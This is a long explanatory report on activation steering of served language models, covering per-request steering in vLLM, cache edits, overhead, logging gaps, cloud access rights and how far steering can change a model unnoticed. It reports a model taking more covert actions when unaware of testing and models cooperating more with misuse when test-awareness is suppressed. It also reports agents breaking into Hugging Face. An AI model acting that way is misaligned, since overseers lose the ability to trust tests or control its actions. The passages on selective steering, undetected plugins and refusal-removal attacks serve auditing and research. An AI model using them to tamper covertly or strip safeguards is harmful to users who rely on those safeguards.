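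To steer individual requests in a shared batch, vLLM-lens reads the engine's record of where each request's rows begin and end, and OrigaMI keeps a table with one bit for each pair of request and edit. An operator can therefore steer only one customer's conversations, even when the same GPU processes them together with other customers' conversations. An outside tester who sends ordinary questions to such a server would receive unsteered answers.

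Shared caches complicate this selectivity. If a steered request stores its keys and values for a common system prompt and an unsteered request reuses them, the unsteered request inherits part of the edit. Blum and colleagues list this as a limitation of their system, which cannot yet apply different edits to requests that share a cached prefix. A steered request can also lose part of its edit. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), whose experiments steered models through hooks on vLLM, warns that when the engine recomputes a cache, the new entries lack the steering.

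### Editing the cache once

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, left the residual stream alone and edited the cache. Their method lets the model read the prompt normally and then, at one token near the end, changes the stored key K and value V at every layer:

K′ = K + cₖSₖ

V′ = V + cᵥSᵥ

Sₖ and Sᵥ are differences in means, computed from keys and values rather than from the residual stream, and cₖ and cᵥ set the strength. Generation then proceeds as usual. The model uses the altered entries when generating every later token, so one edit influences the whole answer, whereas ordinary steering has to repeat its addition at each step.

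The team used this to make small models write out their reasoning. The edit lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's average answer from 156 to 297 tokens but did not reliably make the model more accurate. Its accuracy rose from 83.1 to 85.6 percent on a set of science questions and fell slightly, from 76.3 to 75.8 percent, on a set of arithmetic problems.

Cache steering still requires code in the worker, but that code only has to run briefly for each request. Belitsky and colleagues note that operators can compute cache entries in advance and reuse them, for example for a system prompt. An altered entry for a shared system prompt could then affect many customers' requests until the engine discarded it, even after the code that altered it had stopped running.

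*Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds new entries instead of changing existing ones. It converts a piece of text, such as a description of a personality, into keys and values and makes these available at a few layers (5 of 48 in one model), alongside the normal cache. In 204 test conversations that called for a change of style partway through, a Qwen3 model scored 0.816 for following the new style with this method, compared with 0.438 with a prompt, but the judged quality of its answers dropped from 8.54 to 7.75. The added text never appears in the conversation, so a log of the messages would not include it.

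### How much slower a steered server runs

Adding a steering vector takes almost no computation. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and scaling and adding a vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8,000. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) puts the overhead per token of a fixed vector near zero. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measured almost no slowdown in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes rather than writing it token by token.

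Any noticeable delay comes from the way a tool connects to the engine. Blum and colleagues compared their system with NNsight and TransformerLens, two research tools that run in eager mode. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured a steering framework that wraps the layers when vLLM loads the model. They used all-zero vectors, which keep the answers the same length, to isolate the delay added by the framework.

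| Source | What they steered | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues | One layer with OrigaMI, 8-billion-weight model | 1.2% more time per token |
| Blum and colleagues | The same with NNsight | 154% more time per token |
| Blum and colleagues | The same with TransformerLens | 443% more time per token |
| Xu and colleagues | All 28 layers, 1.5-billion-weight model, batches | 6.5–12.3% fewer tokens per second |
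| Xu and colleagues | The same, one request at a time | 16–21% fewer tokens per second |
| Belitsky and colleagues | Ordinary activation steering | About 15 milliseconds per token instead of 10 |
| Belitsky and colleagues | Cache steering | Almost none |

The teams used different models and hardware, so only comparisons within one team's results are fair. EasySteer has also gained a faster mode since its first tests. Blum and colleagues found that this mode performs about as well as OrigaMI for simple vectors, but the fallback for more complicated edits cuts throughput by up to 39 percent.

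Across nine applications and four models, OrigaMI lowered throughput by an average of 1.84 percent. One model ran slightly faster with some of the edits than without them, which the team traced to a change in memory layout. A customer could hardly tell a difference of one or two percent from normal changes in server load. Someone using a slow research tool on a busy server would be much easier to notice.

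### What changes on the server and what stays the same

Hosts often check a weight file by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. Steering leaves the hash the same, since the vector is in a separate file, in the memory of the process or in a request. Hashing the weights in GPU memory would not reveal steering either, since these too remain as they were. (It would reveal a different kind of tampering, in which someone overwrites the loaded weights and leaves the file alone.)

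The software around the weights does change. With vLLM Hook, the server process's settings name the added component, and the configuration file lists the steered layers. A plug-in that registers itself can leave the launch command unchanged, but its package appears in the list of installed software and the process loads its code. For vLLM-lens, PyPI publishes hashes of the package files and a signed record that links them to a specific version of the source code. An administrator can use these to confirm that the installed copy matches the published one, but not to determine whether the published code is safe or whether anyone has steered with it. Finding such a library doesn't prove wrongdoing, because hosts may also install one for legitimate reasons, such as detecting misuse.

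Logs may show less than an administrator would expect. vLLM calls its most flexible type of plug-in "general", and Embedl's *How to Build a vLLM Plugin* lists changing the engine's internals among its uses. vLLM logs the discovery of general plug-ins only at the debug level, which servers commonly leave switched off, although it logs the discovery of other types at the normal level. Yu and colleagues describe standard monitoring as covering GPU and memory use, errors and the path of each request, but not the model's internal states. A steering vector that arrives with a request would appear in a log of complete requests, but not in one that records only prompts and answers.

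A restart leaves a gap in service and a new process start time, but hosts restart servers for many reasons. Small numerical differences in the model's output are another possible trace. Yu and colleagues found that most of their observation points, which only read activations, left the output bit-for-bit identical, but a few changed it slightly because they prevented the compiler from merging operations. An investigator who reran old requests on a clean server might notice such differences, but ordinary engine updates can cause them too.

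Code inside the serving process can also alter what that process reports about itself, so logs are better evidence when a separate machine collects them. Customers normally can't see these logs, so some proposals rely on remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software a distant machine has loaded.

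## Who has that access, and what can an API customer change instead?

The organisation that operates a model's servers can steer the model from the inside, but its API customers cannot. The operator of the same model may be the developer or a cloud company, depending on where the customer buys access. API customers can change the text they send and, on some models, a few numbers that control how the server picks tokens. Some services also let them order extra training, which changes the weights.

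The table below covers the copy of the model that answers requests. "Yes" applies to the organisation as a whole, but most of its staff have far fewer rights.

| Party | Send text | Set sampling options | Order fine-tuning | Read weights | Write weights | Run code in the serving process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Yes | Rarely | No | No | No | No |
| API customer | Yes | On some models | If the host sells it | No | No | No |
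| Customer of a cloud marketplace | Yes | On some models | If the host sells it | No | No | No |
| Customer with a private deployment of a closed model | Yes | On some models | If the host sells it | No | No | No |
| Router or reseller | Yes, and can alter its customers' text | On some models | If the host sells it | No | No | No |
| Host | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator of an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
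| Outside evaluator | Yes | Usually | By agreement | By agreement | No | No, at most on a research copy |
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | On servers it operates | On servers it operates |

A router forwards requests to one of several hosts, and a reseller sells access to someone else's model. Both can add a system prompt or send a request to a different model, but they can't read or change activations unless they also run the model's servers.

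"Private deployment" is ambiguous. With a closed model, it often means a private network connection, which keeps traffic off the public internet but leaves the same company in charge of the servers. Some agent products let customers run part of the system themselves. With the self-hosted sandboxes described in Anthropic's *Features overview*, the customer's machines carry out the agent's tool calls, while Claude still runs on Anthropic's side. A firm that rents GPUs and loads an open-weight model onto them operates the model itself, so it has all six rights.

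### Who runs Claude in each cloud

Three large cloud companies sell access to Anthropic's Claude models, and in 2026 each offers at least one version that Anthropic runs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google also sell versions that they run.

| Service | Who operates the model servers | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS, though possibly elsewhere for workspaces created before 18 September 2026 |
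| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft's Azure cloud |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure |
| Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google Cloud |
| Claude Models on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Anthropic | Google Cloud |

The AWS rows are based on Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, and the Microsoft rows on its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. For Google, Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* describes the Google-managed service, and its *Claude on Google Cloud* describes the Anthropic-managed one. The Anthropic-managed service launched on 22 October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

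In all six cases the customer pays through the cloud company, so the invoice doesn't show who could steer the model. The vocabulary can also mislead. A Foundry customer "creates a deployment" and names it, but gets an address for sending requests to a service that Anthropic operates.

According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock runs models in accounts that the model providers can't access. The Bedrock team owns a separate account for each provider in each region, and AWS copies the provider's inference and training software into it after the provider delivers a model. Anthropic therefore couldn't log in and add a steering vector to Claude on Bedrock. The software Anthropic delivers could still contain such a change, though, and AWS would then run it.

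This is AWS's own description, and customers have no direct way to check it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also describes a "zero operator access" model for data security. That phrase covers who can see customers' data, but not who can update the serving code, which someone at AWS must be able to do.

Customers who buy through a cloud company don't always get that company's assurances either. AWS's *Feature support* classifies Claude Platform on AWS as a third-party offering, outside AWS's standard compliance programmes and audit reports. A bank that relies on AWS's audits for Bedrock would have to assess Anthropic's controls separately if it switched to Claude Platform on AWS. When Anthropic runs a service on rented cloud machines, the cloud company still controls the hardware, so the customer depends on both companies.

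### System prompts and sampling settings

The easiest substitute for steering is a system prompt. A customer can use one to request a tone, a role or a limit on topics, and for many purposes it works as well as a steering vector or better. Claude's interface also accepts system instructions partway through a conversation, including one type that applies only until the next user message. This is the closest text equivalent to turning steering on and off. But the model still processes the instruction as text and may not follow it, and the customer can't set its strength with a number.

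Developers can restrict even how customers edit the text they send. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, rejects a request that sends back the model's earlier reasoning if the customer has edited the system prompt or messages that came before it. The customer can still make those edits by leaving the reasoning out of the request.

Sampling options act at the end of the run, when the server picks a token from the model's scores. The best known is temperature, T, which divides every score by T before the softmax. In the toy model from the first section, steering gave "yes" a lead of 2 over "no" and a probability of 0.88. At T = 0.5, the lead doubles to 4 and the probability rises to 0.98. Temperature never changes which token has the highest score, so it makes a model more or less predictable without moving it towards any particular behaviour. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, exclude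 unlikely tokens.

These options are becoming less available on Claude. Anthropic warns that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can fail if they set temperature, top-k or top-p, or if they include the opening words of the model's answer.

Anthropic's software kits for customers include a different kind of "hook". Unlike a steering hook, it runs the customer's code on the customer's machine, before each request and after each response, and has access only to what goes over the network.

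### Logit bias

Logit bias looks more like steering because it also adds a number inside the host's software. A logit is the score a token receives before the softmax. If the model gives token t the score zₜ, a customer can add a fixed bias bₜ:

z′ₜ = zₜ + bₜ

Adding a bias bₜ to a token's logit multiplies the token's odds by e to the power of bₜ. A bias of 2 makes the odds about 7.4 times higher, while a large negative bias effectively bans the token. The bias is added after the last layer, so it doesn't change the model's computation for that token. It can affect later tokens only by changing which token the server picks, because the model reads that token on its next run.

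In the toy model, the steering edit also came after the last layer. Adding 2 × (1, 0) always raised the score for "yes" by 2, as a logit bias of 2 would. The difference appears when another layer follows the edit. Suppose this layer takes the state (a, b) and adds max(0, a + b − 3) to a, so it does nothing unless a and b sum to more than 3. One request produces the state (1, 0) and another produces (1, 2). As before, the score for "yes" is a and the score for "no" is 2b.

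| State before the extra layer | "Yes", no change | "Yes", logit bias of 2 | "Yes", steering with 2 × (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| (1, 2) | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The two methods give the same result for the first request. For the second, steering raises the sum from 3 to 5 and the extra layer adds another 2, so the score for "yes" rises by 4 instead of 2. The vector is the same for both requests, but the extra layer combines it with what the state already contains from the text. A real model has dozens of such layers, which is how one vector can make it refuse in words that fit each question.

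A logit bias works token by token. A customer who wants fewer refusals could ban "sorry", but the model could still refuse in many other ways, and the ban would also apply when it should write "sorry" in a letter of apology. The customer could partly get around this by requesting one token at a time and changing the biases to suit the context, but their program would have to choose those biases from the text alone.

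OpenAI offered logit bias with its GPT-3 and GPT-4 models, on a scale from −100 to 100. The open-source engine vLLM also supports it, so anyone hosting an open-weight model can offer it with little effort. Anthropic's list of more than 90 features includes neither logit bias nor fine-tuning. This is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't offer them, but not proof, because the list also omits temperature, which some Claude models accept. The nearest listed feature, structured outputs, forces an answer into a format the customer specifies, such as a form with fixed fields, but doesn't control the disposition behind the answer.

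### Fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service lets a customer change a model's weights while the weights stay on the host's servers. The customer uploads example conversations, the host trains the model or a small add-on module on them, and the customer gets a model name to use in later requests.

This can come very close to steering. Suppose the host freezes all the original weights and trains only one added vector b at one layer. The resulting model computes

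h′ = h + b

at every token, which has the same form as steering with αv. The difference is in who chooses the numbers. Someone with runtime access sets v and α directly and can change them between requests. The fine-tuning customer chooses examples, and the host's training software works out b.

Because the host performs the training, it can refuse customers, screen their examples, test the finished model and withdraw it later. Reading the examples may not be enough, since harmful training data can look harmless one item at a time. Little training may be needed to undo a safeguard. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning could restore, within 16 training steps, harmful capabilities that researchers had tried to remove by a process known as unlearning. The team had the models' weights, so no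 host could screen its data.

### Steering as a service

API customers can't steer a model from the inside because developers choose not to offer it. The vLLM-lens plug-in already lets a server accept steering vectors in web requests, and a host could also accept a feature's name and a steering strength.

Anthropic tried this in 2024 with its Beta Steering API. The sign-up form offered selected developers the ability to adjust some of Claude's internal features, along with documentation and example code. Applicants had to agree not to use the API in production systems or customer-facing apps, and not to use steering to cause harm or bypass Claude's ethical training. Anthropic could monitor what they did and revoke access at any time for any reason. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* described it as research technology that the company might change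 or discontinue.

The developers in this programme had more than black-box access but less than white-box access. They could make some edits to activations but could not choose an arbitrary vector or run their own code. Anthropic chose which features they could adjust, so it could leave out any it thought dangerous. A host could also limit the strength of each edit or log every edit, which is harder when someone has general runtime access.

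The beta did not become an ordinary product. Anthropic's feature list in November 2026 has no steering entry, and neither do its guides to the Microsoft and Google-managed services. No large developer or host is publicly known to sell general control over the activations of its leading closed models. Private programmes for selected customers are harder to rule out, because they may not appear in public documentation. Whether a host sells this control matters less for open-weight models, since anyone with suitable hardware can set up such a service with the tools described in the previous section.

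### What a licence allows and what it makes possible

"Licensing a model" can refer to several arrangements that give very different technical powers. An API licence is permission to send requests to someone else's server, under terms that the developer can enforce by closing the customer's account. Since October 2026, Anthropic has let resellers and gateways identify their end customers, so that it can restrict one end customer without cutting off the whole reseller or gateway.

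Open-weight models come with a licence that may forbid certain uses, including harmful ones, but anyone who downloads the weights can add a vector whether or not the licence allows it. The developer can sue someone who breaks the terms, if it finds out, but it can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

Hosts that run closed models need a third kind of agreement. AWS holds a working copy of Claude for Bedrock, so it has the technical ability to steer that copy even if its contract with Anthropic forbids this. Bedrock customers' own licences don't give them that ability.

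An open-source licence for client software can also be mistaken for access to the model. In October 2026, Anthropic moved its client software kits to Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that lets people modify and redistribute code. The kits only send requests and read responses, so rewriting them gives no access to the model.

### Why evaluators ask for access to internals

Developers have considered making exceptions mainly for outside evaluators. The argument for doing so goes back to Casper and colleagues, who held that auditors limited to sending queries miss failures they could find with stronger attacks, closer study of the model's internals and fine-tuning to bring out hidden capabilities.

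Che and colleagues tested part of this argument by using five input attacks and six "tampering" attacks, which change weights or activations, against a range of unlearning methods. The success of the tampering attacks helped predict how well other input attacks, held back for the test, would do, and the estimates tended to overstate the danger. That makes tampering useful to an auditor who can't try every prompt. The estimate can be far too high, though, as it was for the hardened Llama model that resisted a text attack but not steering.

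A newer reason is that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper from a company that evaluates models for deception, cites an experiment with OpenAI's o3. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when researchers removed reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such reasoning. The researchers had to edit the model's written reasoning, which ordinary customers can't do.

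A model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. When Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of this in 6.5 percent of cases, against 0.8 percent in which the model wrote it down. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have intermediate activations by default wherever they reasonably suspect such unwritten recognition. It also asks for "steerable endpoints", so that if a developer uses a vector to suppress a model's recognition of tests, outside evaluators can switch on an equivalent. As in the 2024 beta, the developer would keep the weights and expose a particular control. Apollo Research would benefit commercially from deeper access, but its argument for parity doesn't depend on that. Outsiders who can't repeat a steering experiment will find it hard to check a developer's claims based on it.

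### What the embedded evaluators have received

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on finished models could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

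Anthropic's arrangement is the broader of the two so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The last exclusion could matter for steering, because evaluators would need to know how the layers fit together to write their own steering code. Without that knowledge, they could still use a tool that Anthropic had prepared.

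OpenAI announced four arrangements in November:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, records of training and tests |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results |
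| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Analysis of model internals |

Goodfire's work comes closest to the access that steering requires, since its researchers study internal representations. OpenAI has promised Goodfire "deep access", but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the term as undefined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the blogger thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

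The engagements are longer than the six days outside investigators spent on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week engagement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation.

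This is still less access than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

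The evaluators mostly use checkpoints and records to study how OpenAI trains, tests and monitors its models. None of the four tasks is to check whether the model on OpenAI's production servers has unauthorised edits.

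## How far can steering change a model before its users notice?

Steering can change a model's behaviour considerably while its answers stay fluent and its general test scores barely change. This works only within a limited range of steering strengths, whose width depends on the model, the behaviour and the request. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, with little on the leading closed ones.

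### What makes a change silent

A change to a deployed model is silent if neither ordinary use nor routine checks reveal it. Four narrower conditions make this testable:

| Condition | How to test it | Does steering meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers stay fluent and on topic | Have people or a second model read a sample | Within a range of strengths |
| General ability holds | Run standard tests before and after | Often, within a similar range |
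| The model's name and weight file stay the same | Compare the name and the file's hash | Yes, since steering touches neither |
| The change shows only on some topics or requests | Compare answers inside and outside the affected area | Only if the operator steers selectively or the vector has narrow effects |

Fluency alone is not enough. The Golden Gate version of Claude wrote good sentences, but nobody could miss the bridge in them.

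Steering is harder to notice when an operator applies it to only some requests, because anyone who monitors a service mostly watches averages. If the operator steers a fraction f of requests, and steering changes some rate by d on those requests, the overall rate changes by only f × d. For example, if steering raises the share of unhelpful answers from 5 to 30 percent, but the operator steers only 2 percent of requests, the overall share rises from 5 to 5.5 percent, which looks like ordinary variation.

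Steering is also harder to notice for a person in a single conversation, who has no unsteered answer to compare with, than for a business that kept last month's answers.

### Why the strength has to be right

At some points in a sentence, several next tokens are nearly tied, and at others only one makes sense. After "I think the policy is", a model could go on with "sensible" or "unwise". After "the United States of", it has almost no choice. Suppose that steering adds α to the score of one token, which starts 2 points behind the favourite at an open choice and 10 points behind at a near-certain one. With only those two tokens to choose from, the softmax gives the steered token these probabilities:

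| α | At an open choice | At a near-certain word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.00007 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| 12 | Over 0.99 | 0.88 |

At a steering strength of 0.5, the model writes much the same text as before. At 4, steering usually produces the intended choice where several words were likely and leaves near-certain words unchanged, so the prose still reads well. At 12, it also overrides the words that keep the sentence coherent. Because the same vector acts at every step, the model keeps producing the same few tokens, and each one becomes part of the input for the next step, which can turn an answer into a loop.

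Strong steering also weakens the influence of the user's question. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before passing it to attention or the MLP, a step that the simplified equations for a layer leave out. If v is as long as h and at right angles to it, adding αv shrinks the part of the rescaled stream that comes from the text to 1/√(1 + α²) of its length without steering. This is 89 percent at α = 0.5, 71 percent at α = 1 and 20 percent at α = 5.

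Real models follow the same pattern. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, successes peaked at intermediate strengths.

### Removing refusals

Steering has been used to attack models since at least 2023, when a paper by Wang and Shu used it for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (cited in Jenny, Dentan and colleagues, 2026, *Activation Surgery*). Later attacks have often targeted refusal, and steering succeeded in 91 percent of cases even against a Llama model trained to withstand disturbed activations.

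*Amnesia* (Raza, Matyunin and colleagues, 2026) examines both compliance and damage, assuming an attacker with full white-box access. The main target was Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, and the main test was 390 questions on subjects such as fraud, malware and medical advice. The unmodified model answered 53.6 percent of them without a stock refusal phrase. With the attack, the best result from several settings was 92.1 percent.

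A deployed model would run with one setting at a time, so the results for a single setting at five strengths are more informative:

| Strength | Did not refuse | Did not refuse, normal text | Did not refuse, text looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 62.3% | 62.3% | 0% |
| Second | 71.8% | 71.5% | 0.3% |
| Middle | 81.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| Fourth | 91.3% | 80.5% | 10.8% |
| Strongest | 96.2% | 66.9% | 29.2% |

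The first column keeps rising with steering strength, but the share of usable answers levels off at the middle strength and later falls. A user would soon notice a model that gets stuck in a loop on three questions in ten, but could easily dismiss a loop on one in a hundred as an ordinary fault.

At the middle strength, the model scored 46.8 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 46.5 percent without the attack. This difference is smaller than the sampling error, which is about 0.4 points for a test of about 14,000 questions. Scores for summarising conversations also hardly changed.

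A steady MMLU score is good evidence against general damage but poor evidence against damage in one area, because the score is an average. If a test had 50 subjects of equal size, and the model dropped from 46 percent to the guessing rate of 25 percent in one of them, its total would fall by only 0.42 points.

The refusal counts also overstate what the attacker gets. They put the attacked model's answer rate on malware requests at 90 percent, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated only 33 percent of its malware answers unsafe. For illegal activity, 30 percent were counted as answered but 60 percent were rated unsafe. That is hard to explain if both measures were applied to the same answers, so the results for individual categories deserve little weight.

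Jenny and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled both the weights and the running process. They used a stricter standard, counting a success only when a person agreed that the answer was of practical use for the harmful request. On 520 such requests, Llama-4-Scout gave useful answers to 32.8 percent under attack and 7.1 percent without it. This comparison favours the attack because it sets the best of 32 attempts per request against a single answer from the unmodified model. On requests about cyberattacks, up to three rounds of manual adjustment raised the success rate from 39.8 to 69.1 percent.

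The attack is badly suited to live traffic because the attempts for one request took almost ten minutes of computing on average, and a person then had to read the best answers.

In both studies, the attacker is also the user, so nobody else's answers change. If a host's model lost its refusals, most customers might never notice, because most never ask for anything it would have refused. The change would meet the fourth condition even if nobody tried to make it selective.

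### Shifting opinions in a commercial model

Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model since replaced by newer ones, more closely resembles covert influence. Anthropic tested whether steering could reduce social bias. It varied the strength of 29 features related to bias and politics from −20 to 20 and measured the effects on the model's general ability and views.

The model's general ability stayed about the same when any of the 29 features was steered between −5 and 5. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, and in some cases the model became unusable. Within the range, its stated opinions changed a lot. Turning the feature for anti-abortion views up from −5 to 5 made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50 percent more often, and turning up a feature for left-wing ideology made it choose them 47 percent less often. (Anthropic seems to mean percentage points.) Someone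 who checked only general ability would have missed these changes.

Turning up a feature also changed answers on other topics. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature about immigration itself increased them by only 3.9 percent. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent. The labels describe the texts in which a feature is active, and Anthropic found that they do not reliably predict the effect of turning the feature up.

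These side effects make it harder to change a model unnoticed. An operator who wants to shift answers about abortion may also shift answers about immigration without knowing it, and a tester who asks about immigration could then find the change. Operators with good intentions can cause unintended shifts too. In a small comparison, prompts written to influence the model's views had side effects of a similar size, so the problem may not be specific to steering.

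The study provides limited evidence about what users notice. The model picked from fixed answers, and a shift in those answers may be more or less obvious in a conversation. The results were also noisy because Anthropic estimated each one from ten samples per question. The study covered only 29 of the millions of features that Anthropic had found.

### Finding a setting that works

Researchers tried many settings to find the ones behind both the Claude and the Llama-2 results. Fan and colleagues show that an untuned attempt can easily fail. For some concepts, steering went from having no effect to making the output incoherent within a small range of α, while for others the usable range was wide. The outcome also depended on the request, though less than on the concept.

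Steering was least successful at producing obvious surface features. With difference-in-means vectors on a Gemma model, it succeeded in 12 percent of attempts for concepts such as emojis or capital letters, 30 percent for behaviors such as asking a clarifying question, and 27 percent for personas and topics. Llama and Qwen models showed the same gap. Readers would notice formatting first, so steering worked better for less conspicuous changes. The team did not test whether steering reduced the models' general ability.

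Settings do not carry over well between models. With probe vectors, the Llama model needed an α more than twenty times smaller than the other two. Jenny and colleagues got their attack to work on Qwen and Mistral models, but Mistral needed quite different settings. When Raza and colleagues tried theirs on Qwen-7B-Chat, the best single setting raised the share of answers without a refusal only from 45.5 to 48.5 percent, and two of the four settings lowered it, so a server that applied one fixed setting would have gained very little. For their headline figure of 64.9 percent, they counted a request as a success if any of the four settings worked.

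Someone with runtime access can search for a better steering setting, and Fan and colleagues greatly reduced the computation this takes. They trained a classifier to predict, from the activations at the first few tokens, whether steering would have no effect, succeed or make the answer incoherent. It correctly predicted 87 to 93 percent of the incoherent answers. It was less accurate on successes, mistaking 20 to 37 percent of them for answers in which steering had no effect.

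When the classifier chose which strengths to try, the search found a working strength about 98 percent as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11 percent as much text. The actual success rate was lower than 98 percent, because for some requests no strength worked. The exhaustive search tried 45 strengths, so the classifier-guided search still generates about as much text as five complete answers for every answer it delivers.

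An operator could therefore discard most incoherent answers before a user saw them, but this would take noticeably more time or hardware. Tuning α once for each topic would take less, but would be less reliable. Low success rates at random strengths are thus weak protection against a patient operator, though they suggest that users would notice a careless operator's change.

### Asking the model about itself

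A suspicious user may not be able to detect steering by asking the model whether it has become more reckless or more biased. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models, using the same vector at the same strength when the models filled in questionnaires about their appetite for risk and when they performed tasks that involved taking risks. Across nine ways of making the vector, largely separate directions controlled how the models described themselves and how they behaved.

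A steered model could therefore take more risks and still describe itself as cautious. It could also describe itself as risk-taking without taking more risks, so an alarming self-description would not prove that anyone had changed its behaviour. The experiment covers only one trait, and the results may differ for others.

### What developers report about their newest models

Anthropic has published some steering results in its system cards, the reports it issues with new models. These experiments mostly measure whether a model behaves worse when it does not suspect it is being tested.

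The question became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that both models' outputs expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic acknowledged this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

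cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures from the system card. Anthropic had an automated investigator examine the model's internal states during safety audits and score how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. In 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the investigator linked that awareness to a specific choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These figures come from reading activations, not from changing them. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

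Steering can supply such an estimate, and Anthropic used it to do so for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the internal representation of being tested made the model cooperate modestly more with harmful system prompts and other misuse, with limited effects on the rest of the tests. The model might therefore be easier to misuse in real conditions than its safety tests suggest. But considering whether a request is a test may also help the model recognise misuse, in which case the suppression removed a defence that would have worked in ordinary use too. thezvi thinks it should not be difficult to find out which explanation is right.

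According to thezvi, the steering also made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them. As in the risk-taking experiment, the model's descriptions of itself changed more readily than the state they described. A developer who checked only the written reasoning could wrongly conclude that the vector had removed the awareness.

These experiments confirm that a developer can change how a recent commercial model behaves from the inside. They were not designed to hide the change, and the published results do not include the general test scores and reader judgements that would show whether users might have noticed.

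### From small models to frontier systems

Fan and colleagues worked with models of 1.7 to 3 billion weights, and Raza and colleagues with models of 7 to 8 billion. Llama-4-Scout is considerably larger but well short of the leading systems of late 2026. Size alone doesn't prevent steering, since the refusal direction worked on a model with 72 billion weights and personality vectors on one with 70 billion. It is much less clear whether the range of harmless strengths widens or narrows as models grow. A more capable model may represent concepts more distinctly, which would allow more precise edits, or it may be better at correcting a disturbance in later layers.

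Damage could also be easier to notice in frontier models because people use them for long tasks. A multiple-choice test needs only one correct token per question, while an agent may carry out hundreds of dependent steps. If steering added a 0.5 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, a multiple-choice score would barely change, but 39 percent of 100-step tasks would fail because of it. An edit that goes unnoticed in a chat could be obvious to someone who uses the same model to write software. An operator could avoid detection by not steering such requests.

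## What can a developer and its staff change after deployment?

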